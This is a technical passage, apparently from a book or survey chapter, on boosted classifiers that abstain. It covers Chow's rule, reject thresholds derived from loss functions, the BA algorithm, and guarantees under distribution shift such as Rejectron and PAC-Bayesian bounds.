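A boosted classifier outputs F(x) rather than q(x). Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, found the connection between them. AdaBoost lowers the average of e^(−yF(x)) over the training examples. With unlimited data, that average becomes an expectation, and if F can be any function, one can minimise the expectation separately at each input. Where the probability of plus is q, the expected loss is

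q e^(−F) + (1 − q) e^F.

Its derivative with respect to F is −q e^(−F) + (1 − q) e^F, which is zero when e^(2F) = q/(1 − q). The best score is therefore

F = ½ ln(q/(1 − q)),

or half the log-odds. In this ideal case, AdaBoost's total therefore corresponds to a probability, as gradient boosting's does.

The size of the score now rises with the probability of the likelier label, so a threshold on |F| reproduces Chow's rule. If c = 0.1, the system should abstain when q lies between 0.1 and 0.9, that is, when |F| is below ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. It therefore answers at a score of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, and abstains at 0.8, which corresponds to 83%.

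*Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Yuan and Wegkamp, 2010) derives the right threshold for other losses. Write the loss as φ(yF). At an input where q is exactly 1 − c, the score that minimizes the expected loss should equal the threshold δ, so the derivative of the expected loss must be zero at δ. This gives φ′(δ)/(φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = c. For the logistic loss, which gradient boosting normally uses with two labels, the threshold is twice as large as for the exponential loss.

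| Cost of abstaining | Probability needed to answer | Threshold, exponential loss | Threshold, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |

These thresholds apply to the raw score. On the normalised scale, each has to be divided by the model's total weight.

Some losses have no correct threshold. The hinge loss, used by support vector machines, is the larger of 1 − yF and zero. Its expected value is lowest at F = 1 whenever q is above 0.5, so an input with a 51% chance of being plus gets the same ideal score as one with a 99% chance. The size of a sum of votes therefore indicates probability only under some losses.

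The rule also changes when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a positive label means default, a missed default costs 1, refusing a good borrower costs 0.5, and a review costs 0.1. Predicting repayment is cheaper than a review when the probability of default, q, is below 0.1, and predicting default is cheaper than a review when q is above 0.8. On AdaBoost's ideal scale, the bank should abstain when the signed score is between −1.10 and +0.69. A single cut-off on |F| would send either too many or too few cases to review.

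### What the ideal case assumes

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a class of functions that contains half the log-odds, and an algorithm that reaches the minimiser. In practice, boosting meets none of these conditions exactly.

The trouble with convergence is easiest to see after a single round. If the first weak learner has an error of 0.3, every input has a score of +0.42 or −0.42. Either score gives the predicted label a probability of 70%, which is the weak learner's average accuracy. With c = 0.1, the system would abstain on every input, including those that are easy to classify. More rounds spread the scores out, but practitioners often stop early to avoid overfitting. Running more rounds indefinitely doesn't solve the problem either, because once a vote classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the exponential loss. The loss then has no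 finite minimiser, and the scores can become extreme.

Whether the class is rich enough depends on how deep the trees are. A vote of stumps is a sum of functions of single columns, so it can't represent a pattern in which two columns matter only in combination. Suppose two yes-or-no columns have four equally common combinations, and the label is positive 95% of the time when exactly one column is yes and 5% otherwise. The best sum of stumps gives every input a score of zero, so a threshold would reject them all, although a tree with two levels of splits could classify each with 95% accuracy.

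Finite data add estimation error. Friedman and colleagues note that each boosting update requires conditional expectations, but averages in the leaves of a tree only approximate them. Yuan and Wegkamp show that if the expected exponential loss of F exceeds the minimum by Δ, then thresholding F at the right value gives a risk at most √(2Δ) above that of Chow's rule. With c = 0.1, abstaining on everything has a risk of only 0.1, so this bound is uninformative until Δ falls below 0.005.

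They also bound Δ for classifiers that minimise the loss over weighted sums of M stumps with limited total weight. Part of Δ shrinks with the number of examples n roughly like M ln n / n, which for 480 stumps and 16,000 examples is 0.29 before constants, far above 0.005. The rest comes from the limits of the class, and more data do not reduce it. Convergence is faster when few inputs have a probability close to c or 1 − c, because small errors in the score seldom change the decision.

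If the threshold is chosen on labelled examples instead of from the formula, the sizes of the scores only need to rank inputs in the same order as the probabilities of the likelier labels. The scores can all be twice too large, for example. If they are distorted more for one label than for the other, separate thresholds can help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a threshold for each class. But if some unreliable inputs have larger scores than reliable inputs with the same predicted label, even a separate threshold for each class can't separate them.

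### A case where every threshold fails

*Boosting with Abstention* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives an example with one feature and a linear predictor. The points on the far left have mixed labels, and to their right are a group of positive points and then a group of negative ones. The best predictor separates the positive group from the negative group, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. It is therefore highly confident about the mixed points, which are far from the boundary.

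Thresholding does badly here, as an invented example shows. Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 10. Labels are coin flips below 2, always plus from 2 to 5, and always minus above 5. The best linear predictor is h(x) = 5 − x, which has an error rate of 10%, all from the coin flips. If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, Chow's rule abstains below 2 and has an average loss of 0.04. A threshold on |h(x)| instead abstains around 5, where the predictor makes no mistakes. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 cuts coverage to 40% and increases selective risk from 10% to 25%. The best threshold is zero, which never abstains and has an average loss of 0.10.

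A sum of stumps can follow any pattern in a single column, so boosted stumps would not fail on this example. They can fail in the same way when the noise depends on two columns. Suppose the label is plus 50% of the time when two yes-or-no answers are both no, and 88% of the time when exactly one is yes. The matching scores are 0 and 1. When both are yes, the label is again plus 50% of the time, but this group is so rare that it barely affects the fit. Because the stumps' scores add, the group gets a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The vote is therefore most confident about inputs that it classifies no better than chance. Deeper trees can give the group a separate leaf, but only with enough training examples from it.

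### Learning when to abstain

Cortes and colleagues avoid this restriction by training two functions together. The sign of the predictor h gives the label, and the system abstains when the rejector r is zero or negative. Thresholding is the special case in which r(x) = |h(x)| − γ for some fixed γ. Their BA algorithm boosts pairs of predictors and rejectors.

The actual cost is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, which is hard to minimise directly because it jumps. BA minimises a smooth, convex upper bound, called a surrogate loss:

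e^(a(r(x) − y h(x))) + c e^(−b r(x)).

Here a and b are positive constants. If the system gives a wrong answer, r is positive and y h is zero or negative, so the first term is above 1. If it abstains, the second term is at least c.

The ratio of b to a determines whether minimising this loss leads to the right decisions. At an input where the probability of plus is q, the best h is the log-odds divided by 2a. Substituting it reduces the expected first term to 2√(q(1 − q)) e^(ar). Minimising over r then gives a positive value exactly when √(q(1 − q)) is less than cb/(2a). Chow's rule answers when q(1 − q) is less than c(1 − c). The two conditions agree if and only if

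b/a = 2√((1 − c)/c).

Cortes and colleagues set a to 1, so b is 6 when c = 0.1. If b were also 1, the ideal rejector would answer only when the likelier label had a probability above about 99.75%.

In the ideal case, BA and a threshold on AdaBoost's score accept the same inputs. The rejector can improve on the threshold only when the available functions or the data are limited, as in the linear example.

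The training procedure resembles AdaBoost's, except that each training example has two weights. One is proportional to e^(r − yh), so it is large when the current vote favours answering but gets the label wrong. The other is proportional to e^(−br), so it is large when the current vote favours abstaining. All the weights start equal. In each round, BA looks for the base pair that lowers the surrogate loss fastest, balancing the pair's weighted error against its weighted tendency to abstain. It then adjusts the pair's voting weight, keeping it non-negative, and recomputes both sets of example weights. The final h and r sum over the same pairs with the same voting weights. A penalty on the total voting weight limits overfitting. Without the rejectors, the procedure is AdaBoost with that penalty.

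For the base pairs, Cortes and colleagues use abstention stumps, which cut a column twice instead of once and assign plus, minus and abstain to the three intervals. For example, a stump might predict default for incomes below 20,000, predict repayment above 60,000 and abstain in between. One of the six possible assignments solves the linear example exactly, with cuts at 2 and 5. The two cuts can usually be optimised separately, which takes time linear in the number of examples once the column is sorted, whereas checking every pair of cuts would take quadratic time.

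BA has a margin guarantee too. Its expected loss is at most the average surrogate loss on the training set, computed after dividing h and r by a chosen margin, plus terms for how well the classes of base predictors and rejectors can fit random labels, which measures their complexity. The rejectors' complexity is weighted 1 + b times as heavily as the predictors', or seven times at c = 0.1, so the guarantee becomes looser as c decreases. Like the earlier margin bounds, it holds only for new data from the training distribution.

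### BA against a tuned threshold

Cortes and colleagues compared BA with ordinary AdaBoost followed by a threshold chosen on validation data. They used six small data sets from the public UCI repository. They randomly split each set into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and repeated this five times. BA ran for 200 rounds, and the penalty for abstaining ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. The table gives the results for a penalty of 0.25.

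| Data set | Examples | Average cost, threshold / BA | Share abstained, threshold / BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 400 | 0.067 / 0.043 | 3% / 6% |
| Cod | 369 | 0.083 / 0.068 | 13% / 4% |
| Pima | 768 | 0.235 / 0.190 | 89% / 25% |
| Haberman | 306 | 0.250 / 0.234 | 100% / 19% |
| Australian | 690 | 0.209 / 0.120 | 79% / 14% |
| Banknote | 1,372 | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.3% / 0.5% |

Cortes and colleagues report that BA did better in all cases in their main comparison, which covers the skin, cod and pima data sets. Their full results contain three exceptions among the 27 combinations of data set and cost, including a near-tie on cod. Over all six data sets and the nine costs up to 0.45, BA had the lower average cost in 39 comparisons, the threshold had the lower in 14, and one was a tie. Eight of the threshold's 14 wins were on banknote, where both methods made almost no errors.

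The baseline seems to have been at a disadvantage. On pima, at an abstention cost of 0.45, it abstained on 92% of cases, for an average cost of 0.42. A modified support vector machine in the same experiment answered 97% of cases at an average cost of 0.26, so a boosted classifier that never abstained would very probably have beaten 0.42 too. The likely cause is that the candidate thresholds started at 0.08 instead of zero. The baseline used scikit-learn, which divides AdaBoost's scores by the total voting weight. These scores can be very small on noisy data, as AdaBoost's margins were on the Higgs data, and a lowest threshold of 0.08 would then reject most inputs regardless of the abstention cost.

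On skin and cod the baseline abstained at reasonable rates, so those comparisons are fairer. BA still had the lower cost, but each test set contained only about 75 to 80 examples. At a cost of 0.25, its advantage equaled roughly two errors per test set on skin and one on cod. These random splits provide modest evidence that a learned rejector helps when the test cases resemble the training cases. They provide no evidence about shifted data, where the rejector, like the score, is a fixed function of the inputs.

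### Averaging rules instead of boosting them

*Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers* (Freund, Mansour and Schapire, 2004) proposes a vote designed for abstention. Every rule in a finite set votes with weight e^(−s·error), where error is the rule's error rate on the training set and s is a chosen constant. For an input x, let W₊ and W₋ be the total weights of the rules that predict plus and minus, respectively. The classifier computes the log-ratio (1/s) ln(W₊/W₋), predicts its sign if its absolute value exceeds a threshold Δ, and abstains otherwise.

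These weights can differ sharply from AdaBoost's. Take ten training examples again, with a first rule that misclassifies three and receives a voting weight of 0.42. Suppose a second rule classifies those three correctly but misclassifies four of the other seven. Its unweighted training error is 40%, but its error under AdaBoost's updated example weights is 29%, so its voting weight is 0.46. AdaBoost gives the less accurate rule more influence because it corrects the first rule's mistakes. The averaged classifier's weights depend only on each rule's unweighted training error, so with s = 100 the second rule gets about 1/22,000 of the first rule's weight.

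The benefit is a stable log-ratio. Replacing one of m training examples changes each rule's training error by at most 1/m, and this changes (1/s) times the logarithm of any total weight by at most 1/m, however many rules there are. Freund and colleagues use this to compare the log-ratio with the one that the rules' true error rates would produce. If

Δ = 2√(ln(√2/δ)/m) + s/(8m),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the classifier answers and contradicts the sign of the true log-ratio on at most a fraction δ of inputs. With 16,000 examples, δ = 5% and s = 100, Δ is about 0.03, so the classifier answers only when one label has about 19 times the weight of the other. Unlike the margin theorem, this guarantee does not depend on the number of rules.

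Agreement with the true log-ratio is useful only if that ratio is accurate. Let ε be the error rate of the best single rule. Freund and colleagues show that, for suitable s and Δ, the classifier makes mistakes on at most a fraction of about 2ε of inputs and abstains on at most about 5ε, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The bound on abstentions does depend on the number of rules. With 480 stumps, δ = 5% and the remaining parameter in the middle of its range, it applies only above about 210 million training examples.

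The factor of 2 in the error bound is unavoidable because the vote can be confidently wrong. Suppose every rule is right on all inputs except a fraction 2ε, and on those inputs each rule is independently wrong slightly more than half of the time. Each rule then has an error rate of about ε. With enough rules, however, a small majority votes for the wrong label on nearly all of the difficult inputs. If that majority is just large enough to clear the threshold, the vote answers those inputs incorrectly instead of abstaining.

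The log-ratio also measures a different quantity from the ideal boosted score. Freund and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about which rule is best, given a finite training set, which is a form of knowledge uncertainty. In their example, one of 100 rules has an error rate of 10% and the others have error rates above 20%. After a few hundred training examples, the best rule is likely to outweigh all the others combined. The log-ratio is then far from zero everywhere, so the classifier never abstains, although it is wrong on 10% of inputs. The ideal boosted score, half the log-odds, would be close to zero on any of those inputs whose labels were unpredictable.

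The reverse happens when the set of rules contains every possible function on a finite domain. Each label then gets exactly half the weight at any input missing from the training set. The log-ratio there is zero, so the classifier abstains even if the label is perfectly predictable. Computing the weights requires the training error of every rule, which is practical for 480 stumps but not for full-sized trees.

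## What can be proved when the test distribution changes

The guarantees so far all require new data to come from the training distribution. When they don't, a useful bound needs some other assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Several weaker assumptions are enough, but pure concept shift can violate all of them.

### Concept shift leaves every score unchanged

Under pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so the distribution of scores does too, but the error rate can take any value from 0 to 100%. Making each label match the classifier's prediction with probability 1 − e, without changing the inputs, produces a shift with error rate e. The value of e can also vary with confidence, so every prediction above the abstention threshold could be wrong and every prediction below it right.

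Suppose a bank's classifier answers 6,000 of 10,000 applications a year, and 120 of those answers were wrong last year, a selective risk of 2%. This year's applicants have the same records, but interest rates have risen and 600 of the answers will be wrong. Coverage, average confidence and the distribution of every column are the same in both years. Any abstention rule based on the scores or the inputs therefore accepts the same applicants as last year, but the selective risk is now 10%. The bank can detect this increase only from loan outcomes.

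A bound on concept shift also bounds the rise in selective risk. If the probability of default changes by at most three percentage points for every applicant, selective risk rises by at most three points at any threshold. If the change is three points on average over all applicants, selective risk could rise by five points, because the change could fall entirely on the 60% that the system answers. Checking either condition requires labels from the new distribution.

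Covariate shift can be just as bad when the test inputs are unlike the training inputs. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) describe learning under arbitrary covariate shift as impossible for a standard classifier, which has to classify every input and sees no test data during training.

### Reweighting the training examples

Boosting has a built-in guarantee against one kind of shift. AdaBoost changes the weights of the training examples in every round, and each weighting is a small covariate shift confined to the training set. The connection can be made exact with a two-player game in which one player chooses weights for the examples and the other chooses a weak learner. The second player's payoff is the weak learner's edge, which is the weight of the examples it gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong. A weak learner with a weighted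 error of 30% has an edge of 0.4.

Take any weighted vote and any weighting of the examples. The vote's smallest margin is at most its weighted average margin. That average equals the average edge of the weak learners, taken with their voting weights, which is at most the largest edge. So the smallest margin of any vote is at most the largest edge under any weighting. The minimax theorem for such games adds that the two meet:

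largest achievable minimum margin = smallest value, over all weightings, of the best weak learner's edge.

Suppose there are three examples and three weak learners, and each learner misclassifies a different example. An equal vote gives every example a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Under equal example weights, every weak learner has an edge of 1/3. Under any other weighting, some example has a weight below 1/3, and the weak learner that misclassifies it has an edge above 1/3. Both sides of the equation are therefore 1/3.

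If, for every weighting of the training examples, some weak learner has a positive edge, then some weighted vote of the weak learners classifies all the training examples correctly. That vote has zero error on any reweighted version of the training set, even one with all the weight on a single example. This is a weak guarantee, because a lookup table that memorised the training labels would also have it. It also does not depend on the size of the margins.

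The guarantee doesn't carry over to new examples, because reweighting can only move weight among examples already in the sample. If a group makes up 0.1% of applicants, a training set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In that case, no weighting can represent a branch where they are half of the customers. If the set contains one or two members of the group, the vote fits those cases and may still misclassify the next one. Extending the result to new examples requires a bound like the margin theorem, which assumes that the distribution stays the same.

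In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied the case where some training errors remain and the weights are capped. Their measure, the α-CVaR loss, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples, so no example can receive more than 1/α times its original weight. They showed that an ordinary classifier with average error e has an α-CVaR loss of e/α, or 1 if e/α exceeds 1. A classifier with a 2% error rate has a loss of 20% on the worst tenth of the data and 100% on the worst fiftieth. For a given α, this loss depends only on e, so training an ordinary classifier for the worst case can't achieve a lower loss than minimizing its average error.

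Zhai and colleagues get around this result by randomising. For each input, the system draws one base model, with probabilities given by the voting weights, and uses that model's label. With two labels, the chance of an error on an example is the share of the vote that is wrong, or (1 − margin)/2. The α-CVaR loss then depends on the average of the lowest margins, so the size of the margins matters again. They give the example of five models that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every example. A single model with that accuracy has a 10%-CVaR loss of 1, while a random draw from the five has a loss of only 0.2. But an ordinary majority vote of the same five models would make no errors, so the example shows an advantage for randomising over a single model but not over voting.

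Zhai and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds the capped example weights under which the existing models do worst and trains a new model with those weights. It then solves a linear programme for the voting weights. One version comes within δ of the base learner's error guarantee after about (32/δ²) ln(1/α) models, or roughly 7,400 for δ = α = 0.1. The experiments, on one dataset of criminal records and three of images, used a faster variant with 50 or 100 neural networks. At small α the ensembles had much lower α-CVaR loss on test data than a single network, and at large α about the same. However, the improvement came with lower accuracy on examples from the majority, and the theorems cover only the training loss. Randomising also discards the information that abstention relies on, so on an input with a normalised score of 0.1 the system would give the label with less voting weight 45%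 of the time instead of abstaining.

### When no input becomes much more frequent

The factor 1/α in the formula for ordinary classifiers also limits errors on new data, provided that it limits the density ratio of the whole distribution and not only of the sample. Suppose that no input is more than B times as frequent in the test distribution as in the training distribution, and that the relation between input and label is unchanged. The probability of a confident error is a sum over the inputs that the system answers. Each term is the input's frequency times the probability that the prediction is wrong. Moving to the test distribution multiplies each term by at most B, so

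probability of a confident error on test data ≤ B × probability of a confident error on training-distribution data.

Selective risk on test data is the rate of confident errors divided by the coverage, which the system's operator can measure without labels. If confident errors make up 0.2% of inputs in the training distribution, B is 20 and test coverage is 50%, then confident errors make up at most 4% of test inputs and the selective risk is at most 8%. If coverage in the training distribution is 60%, the selective risk there is 0.33%.

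The bound is exact in the worst case. In the earlier example of a bank branch, a group that the classifier always gets confidently wrong grows from 0.1% to 50% of applicants. B is 500, so the bound is 500 × 0.1% = 50%, which equals the actual error rate. As with the bound based on training margins, a higher threshold can loosen the limit on selective risk. Halving the confident errors to 0.1% while lowering test coverage to 20% raises that limit from 8% to 10%.

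Both inputs to the calculation are uncertain in practice. The 0.2% has to be estimated from labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on. If 8 of 4,000 such examples are confident errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.36% at 95% confidence, which raises the limit on selective risk to about 14%. B is harder to estimate because it is a maximum over all inputs. A group that makes up one in 100,000 of the training distribution has an 85% chance of not appearing among 16,000 examples, in which case it would be impossible to tell from the data whether its density ratio was 20 or 2,000.

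A bound is still possible when a few test inputs are foreign, even though their density ratio is infinite. We can apply the factor B to inputs whose ratio is at most B and count every other answered input as an error. If 1% of test inputs are foreign and the system answers all of them, the limit on confident errors in the example becomes 5% and the limit on selective risk becomes 10%. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument for abstentions: among test inputs with a ratio of at most B, abstentions are at most B times as frequent as in the training distribution. This limit is informative only when abstentions are rare in the training distribution. If a system abstains on 40% of that distribution, any B above 2.5 allows it to abstain on all of these test inputs.

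### How many votes have to change

The size of the score affects the density-ratio bound only by determining which inputs the system answers. It also limits how easily a change in an input can change the prediction. Suppose each weak learner outputs +1 or −1 and the weights sum to 1. When a weak learner of weight a changes its vote, the normalised score moves by 2a. A prediction with normalised score s can therefore change only if weak learners with a combined weight of at least |s|/2 change their votes. For it to become a confident prediction of the other label, their combined weight must exceed (|s| + τ)/2, where τ is the threshold for answering.

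In the earlier example with five weak learners, four voted plus on input A, with weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the last voted minus, for a score of 0.8. The table shows what happens at a threshold of 0.5 if some of the plus votes change.

| Weights of the votes that change | Combined weight | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.8 | answers plus |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2 | abstains |
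| 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.2 | abstains |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.6 | answers minus |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.90 | −1.0 | answers minus |

If the true label is still plus, losing the largest vote makes the classifier abstain, which is what a threshold should do. Losing all four makes it give a wrong answer with higher confidence than it had in the original correct one.

The bound is useful when only a limited part of the voting weight can change. Suppose the vote consists of stumps, and those that split on income have a combined weight of 0.15. Any prediction with a confidence above 0.30 then keeps its label, however wrong the recorded income is. Full-sized trees offer less protection because most of them may use income somewhere, in which case nearly the whole vote can change at once. In gradient boosting, trees output real numbers, so the equivalent limit applies to the raw score.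 If we take the difference between the largest and smallest leaf values in each tree that uses income, the raw score can change by at most the sum of these differences.

A limit on the average change in votes also limits the share of a population whose confident predictions can change. Suppose a change in how the bank records data alters an average of 5% of the voting weight per applicant. By Markov's inequality, at most 20% of applicants can have 25% or more of their voting weight altered. A label predicted with confidence above 0.5 can change only if at least 25% of the weight is altered, so at most 20% of all applicants can have had a confidence above 0.5 and now receive a different label.

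These results compare a prediction with the prediction for an earlier version of the same input. They suit noise, missing values or a faulty sensor, where the original input existed and its true label has not changed. A new kind of applicant has no earlier version, so changed votes cannot be counted. The bound concerns only whether the predicted label changes, so it preserves wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

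### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Measuring how strongly the weak learners disagree on test inputs requires no labels. PAC-Bayesian theory uses this disagreement to bound the error. Its basic quantity is the Gibbs risk, the error rate of a single weak learner drawn at random with the voting weights as probabilities. The weighted vote's error is at most twice the Gibbs risk.

Two voters drawn independently, in proportion to their voting weight, disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the weight that is for plus. The normalised score is f = 2p − 1, so this probability equals (1 − f²)/2. It is 0.18 on input A, where f is 0.8, and 0.495 on input B, where f is 0.1. Averaging this probability over the unlabelled test inputs gives the expected disagreement d, which therefore summarises confidence on the test data.

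Older bounds for a change of distribution usually add three terms: the error on the training distribution, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and a term that cannot be measured without test labels. Germain and colleagues proved such a bound for weighted votes in 2013, using the difference between d on the training inputs and d on the test inputs as the distance. Its last term contains the Gibbs risk of the best possible voting weights for the test distribution, plus the disagreement between those weights and the learned ones on both distributions. This term changes with the learned weights, so an algorithm that ignores it may increase it. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) improves on this bound but still compares the two distributions by average disagreement.

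Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, took a different route. They split the Gibbs risk into half the disagreement plus the joint error e, the probability that two randomly drawn voters are both wrong. On an example with margin m, the joint error is ((1 − m)/2)². Disagreement needs no labels, so only the joint error has to carry over from the training distribution:

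Gibbs risk on test data ≤ d/2 + β·e + η.

Here d depends on the test inputs and e on the training distribution. β is the largest ratio of an input-label pair's frequency in the test distribution to its frequency in the training distribution. η is the share of the test distribution made up of cases absent from the training distribution, multiplied by the highest error that any voter has on those cases.

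Suppose every training margin is 0.8, so e is 0.01. Suppose also that half of the test inputs have a confidence of 0.8 and the other half have a confidence of 0.6, so d is 0.25. If β is 3 and η is 0.01, the Gibbs risk is at most 0.125 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 16.5%, and the vote's error is at most 33%.

The data do not supply β or η. Under covariate shift, β is the largest density ratio, and Germain and colleagues suggest estimating it from unlabelled data. Under concept shift, both terms depend on test labels. If applicants with a given record always repaid in the training distribution but always default in the test distribution, that combination of record and label is new and counts towards η. Neither term changes with the voting weights. An algorithm choosing the weights can ignore η because it only adds a constant, but β sets how heavily joint error counts relative to disagreement and so affects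 which weights are best. Germain and colleagues treat β as a setting to be tuned. A version of the bound that replaces the largest ratio with an average tolerates a few very large ratios, but it raises the joint error to a power below one. In the mildest common case, this turns a joint error of 0.01 into 0.1.

For boosted trees, the factor of two makes the bound nearly useless. With no shift, the bound reduces to 1 minus the mean margin. AdaBoost's mean training margin on the Forest Cover data was 0.17, which gives a limit of 83%, but its test error was only 3.3%. Germain and colleagues avoid the problem by specialising to linear classifiers, using random voters whose combined vote equals a single linear classifier. Their algorithm, DALC, minimises a weighted sum of the disagreement on test inputs, the joint error on training examples and the squared size of the classifier's weights. *PAC-Bayes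 and Domain Adaptation* (2017) develops two similar algorithms.

Minimising the disagreement term increases the scores on unlabelled test inputs. This is sensible if the test inputs form clusters that each have a single label, because the boundary then moves into the gap between clusters. Otherwise it raises confidence without any evidence that the predictions have improved. If all voters make the same mistake, the disagreement is zero, and only β·e and η account for the error. The bound also applies to the average error over all inputs, so it does not limit the selective risk on inputs that score above a threshold.

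### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Stronger guarantees exist for systems that may abstain and can see the unlabelled test inputs beforehand. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any test distribution, as long as the labelling rule stays fixed and belongs to a known class of classifiers. They aim for few test inputs answered wrongly and few abstentions on inputs from the training distribution. Abstentions on test data can be limited only relative to the size of the shift, because all the test inputs might be unlike the training data. Their rate is at most the abstention rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs.

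The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h that makes no training errors. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

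The proof relies on the true labelling rule being in the class and agreeing with h on all training examples. If h still answered more than a fraction ε of the test inputs wrongly, the true rule would be a candidate for the next round, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, which is why it seldom abstains on new inputs from the training distribution.

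For example, suppose the true rule is that applicants repay exactly when their income lies in some interval. In the training data, those who repay earn between 30,000 and 80,000, and the nearest defaulters on either side earn 20,000 and 100,000. Intervals that fit this data disagree about incomes between 20,000 and 30,000 and between 80,000 and 100,000, so Rejectron abstains there if enough test inputs fall in those gaps. It predicts default for an applicant who earns two million, because any interval containing both 80,000 and two million would also contain the defaulter at 100,000. Distance from the training data is therefore no reason to abstain when the assumption about the rule determines the label, though the prediction may be wrong if that assumption is false.

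The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples each of labelled training data and unlabelled test data, the abstention rate on the training distribution is at most

√(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and the rate of answered errors on the test distribution is at most twice that, with probability 1 − δ. With d = 10, δ = 5% and 16,000 examples of each kind, the limits are 23% and 46%. With a million, they are 3.4% and 6.8%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic factors. Large votes of deep trees have a much higher VC dimension than 10. They can often fit the training data and still disagree on most other inputs, in which case Rejectron would abstain on nearly everything.

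Noisy labels also weaken the result. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of 2% on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that both the test errors and the abstentions on training-distribution data stay below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary letters. The other half was capitals in the first set and thousands of nearly identical copies of images that a classifier had got wrong in the second. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 77% on the set with copies. The second rate may refer to the copies alone, because it seems too high for a set that was half ordinary letters, on which the network was almost perfect. SelectiveNet failed on the copies because it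 judges each input separately, as a confidence threshold does, and so cannot detect that the same mistake is repeated thousands of times. The simplified algorithm trained a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained on those that were clearly test inputs. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test sets and rarely abstained on ordinary letters, both with a random forest and with a neural network, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not test it with boosted trees.

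Rejectron needs a learner that can find the best classifier even when the labels are arbitrary, which can be computationally hard. Kalai and Kanade replace this learner with one that only has to avoid one kind of error. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a classifier to flag test inputs while almost never flagging training inputs, and abstains on the inputs that classifier flags. They mention that it could help to use a margin and flag only the inputs about which the flagging classifier is most confident. That confidence is about whether an input came from the test or training data, so it is separate from the confidence of the original prediction.

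A boosting algorithm can abstain without using the size of the vote. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) considers a stream of T inputs in which an adversary can replace any number of ordinary inputs with inputs of its choice. The labels remain correct, the learner sees each label after its decision, and abstaining on the adversary's inputs is not penalized. Each weak learner in the paper's algorithm, AbstainBoost, starts from a guess about which early inputs were ordinary. It uses those inputs to estimate how much the classifiers that fit the labels seen so far still disagree. If neither possible label for the next input would reduce this disagreement much, the weak learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more disagreement, so that every mistake rules out many classifiers.

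AbstainBoost ignores each weak learner's earliest predictions and then works in layers. Within a layer, it follows the majority if enough weak learners still give a label, and otherwise abstains. It therefore answers when many weak learners give a label, even if the majority is narrow, and abstains when only a few do, even if they all agree. A threshold on the normalised score would do the opposite in both cases.

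If the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, one setting of the algorithm keeps both the mistakes and the abstentions on ordinary inputs to the order of T^(3/4), where T is the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors and the square of the VC dimension. For a million inputs, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 3%. Yu and Blanchard also prove that some classes force a trade-off. For any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can cause either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 abstentions on ordinary inputs. The algorithm is far from practical because it runs one weak learner for every set of rounds up to a certain size and every labelling of that set. With 1,000 rounds, sets of ten alone require more than 10²⁶ weak learners.

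## How well the score ranks errors when nothing has shifted

When new inputs come from the training distribution, we can check on held-out labelled examples whether predictions with larger scores are right more often. In the main experiments on boosting, they were right more often. But without recalibration, the size of an AdaBoost score is a poor estimate of the probability that the prediction is right, and the score's size keeps changing as training continues.

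### The S-shaped reliability curve

In the classic experiment, first presented in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*) ran AdaBoost on eight problems with two labels, including letter recognition, particle physics and two medical data sets. They used the share of the voting weight for the positive label as its predicted probability. This share equals (1 + f)/2, where f is the normalised score, so a score of 0.4 becomes 70%. They sorted the test examples into ten bins by vote share and compared the average vote share in each bin with the fraction of examples that were positive. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on its diagonal.

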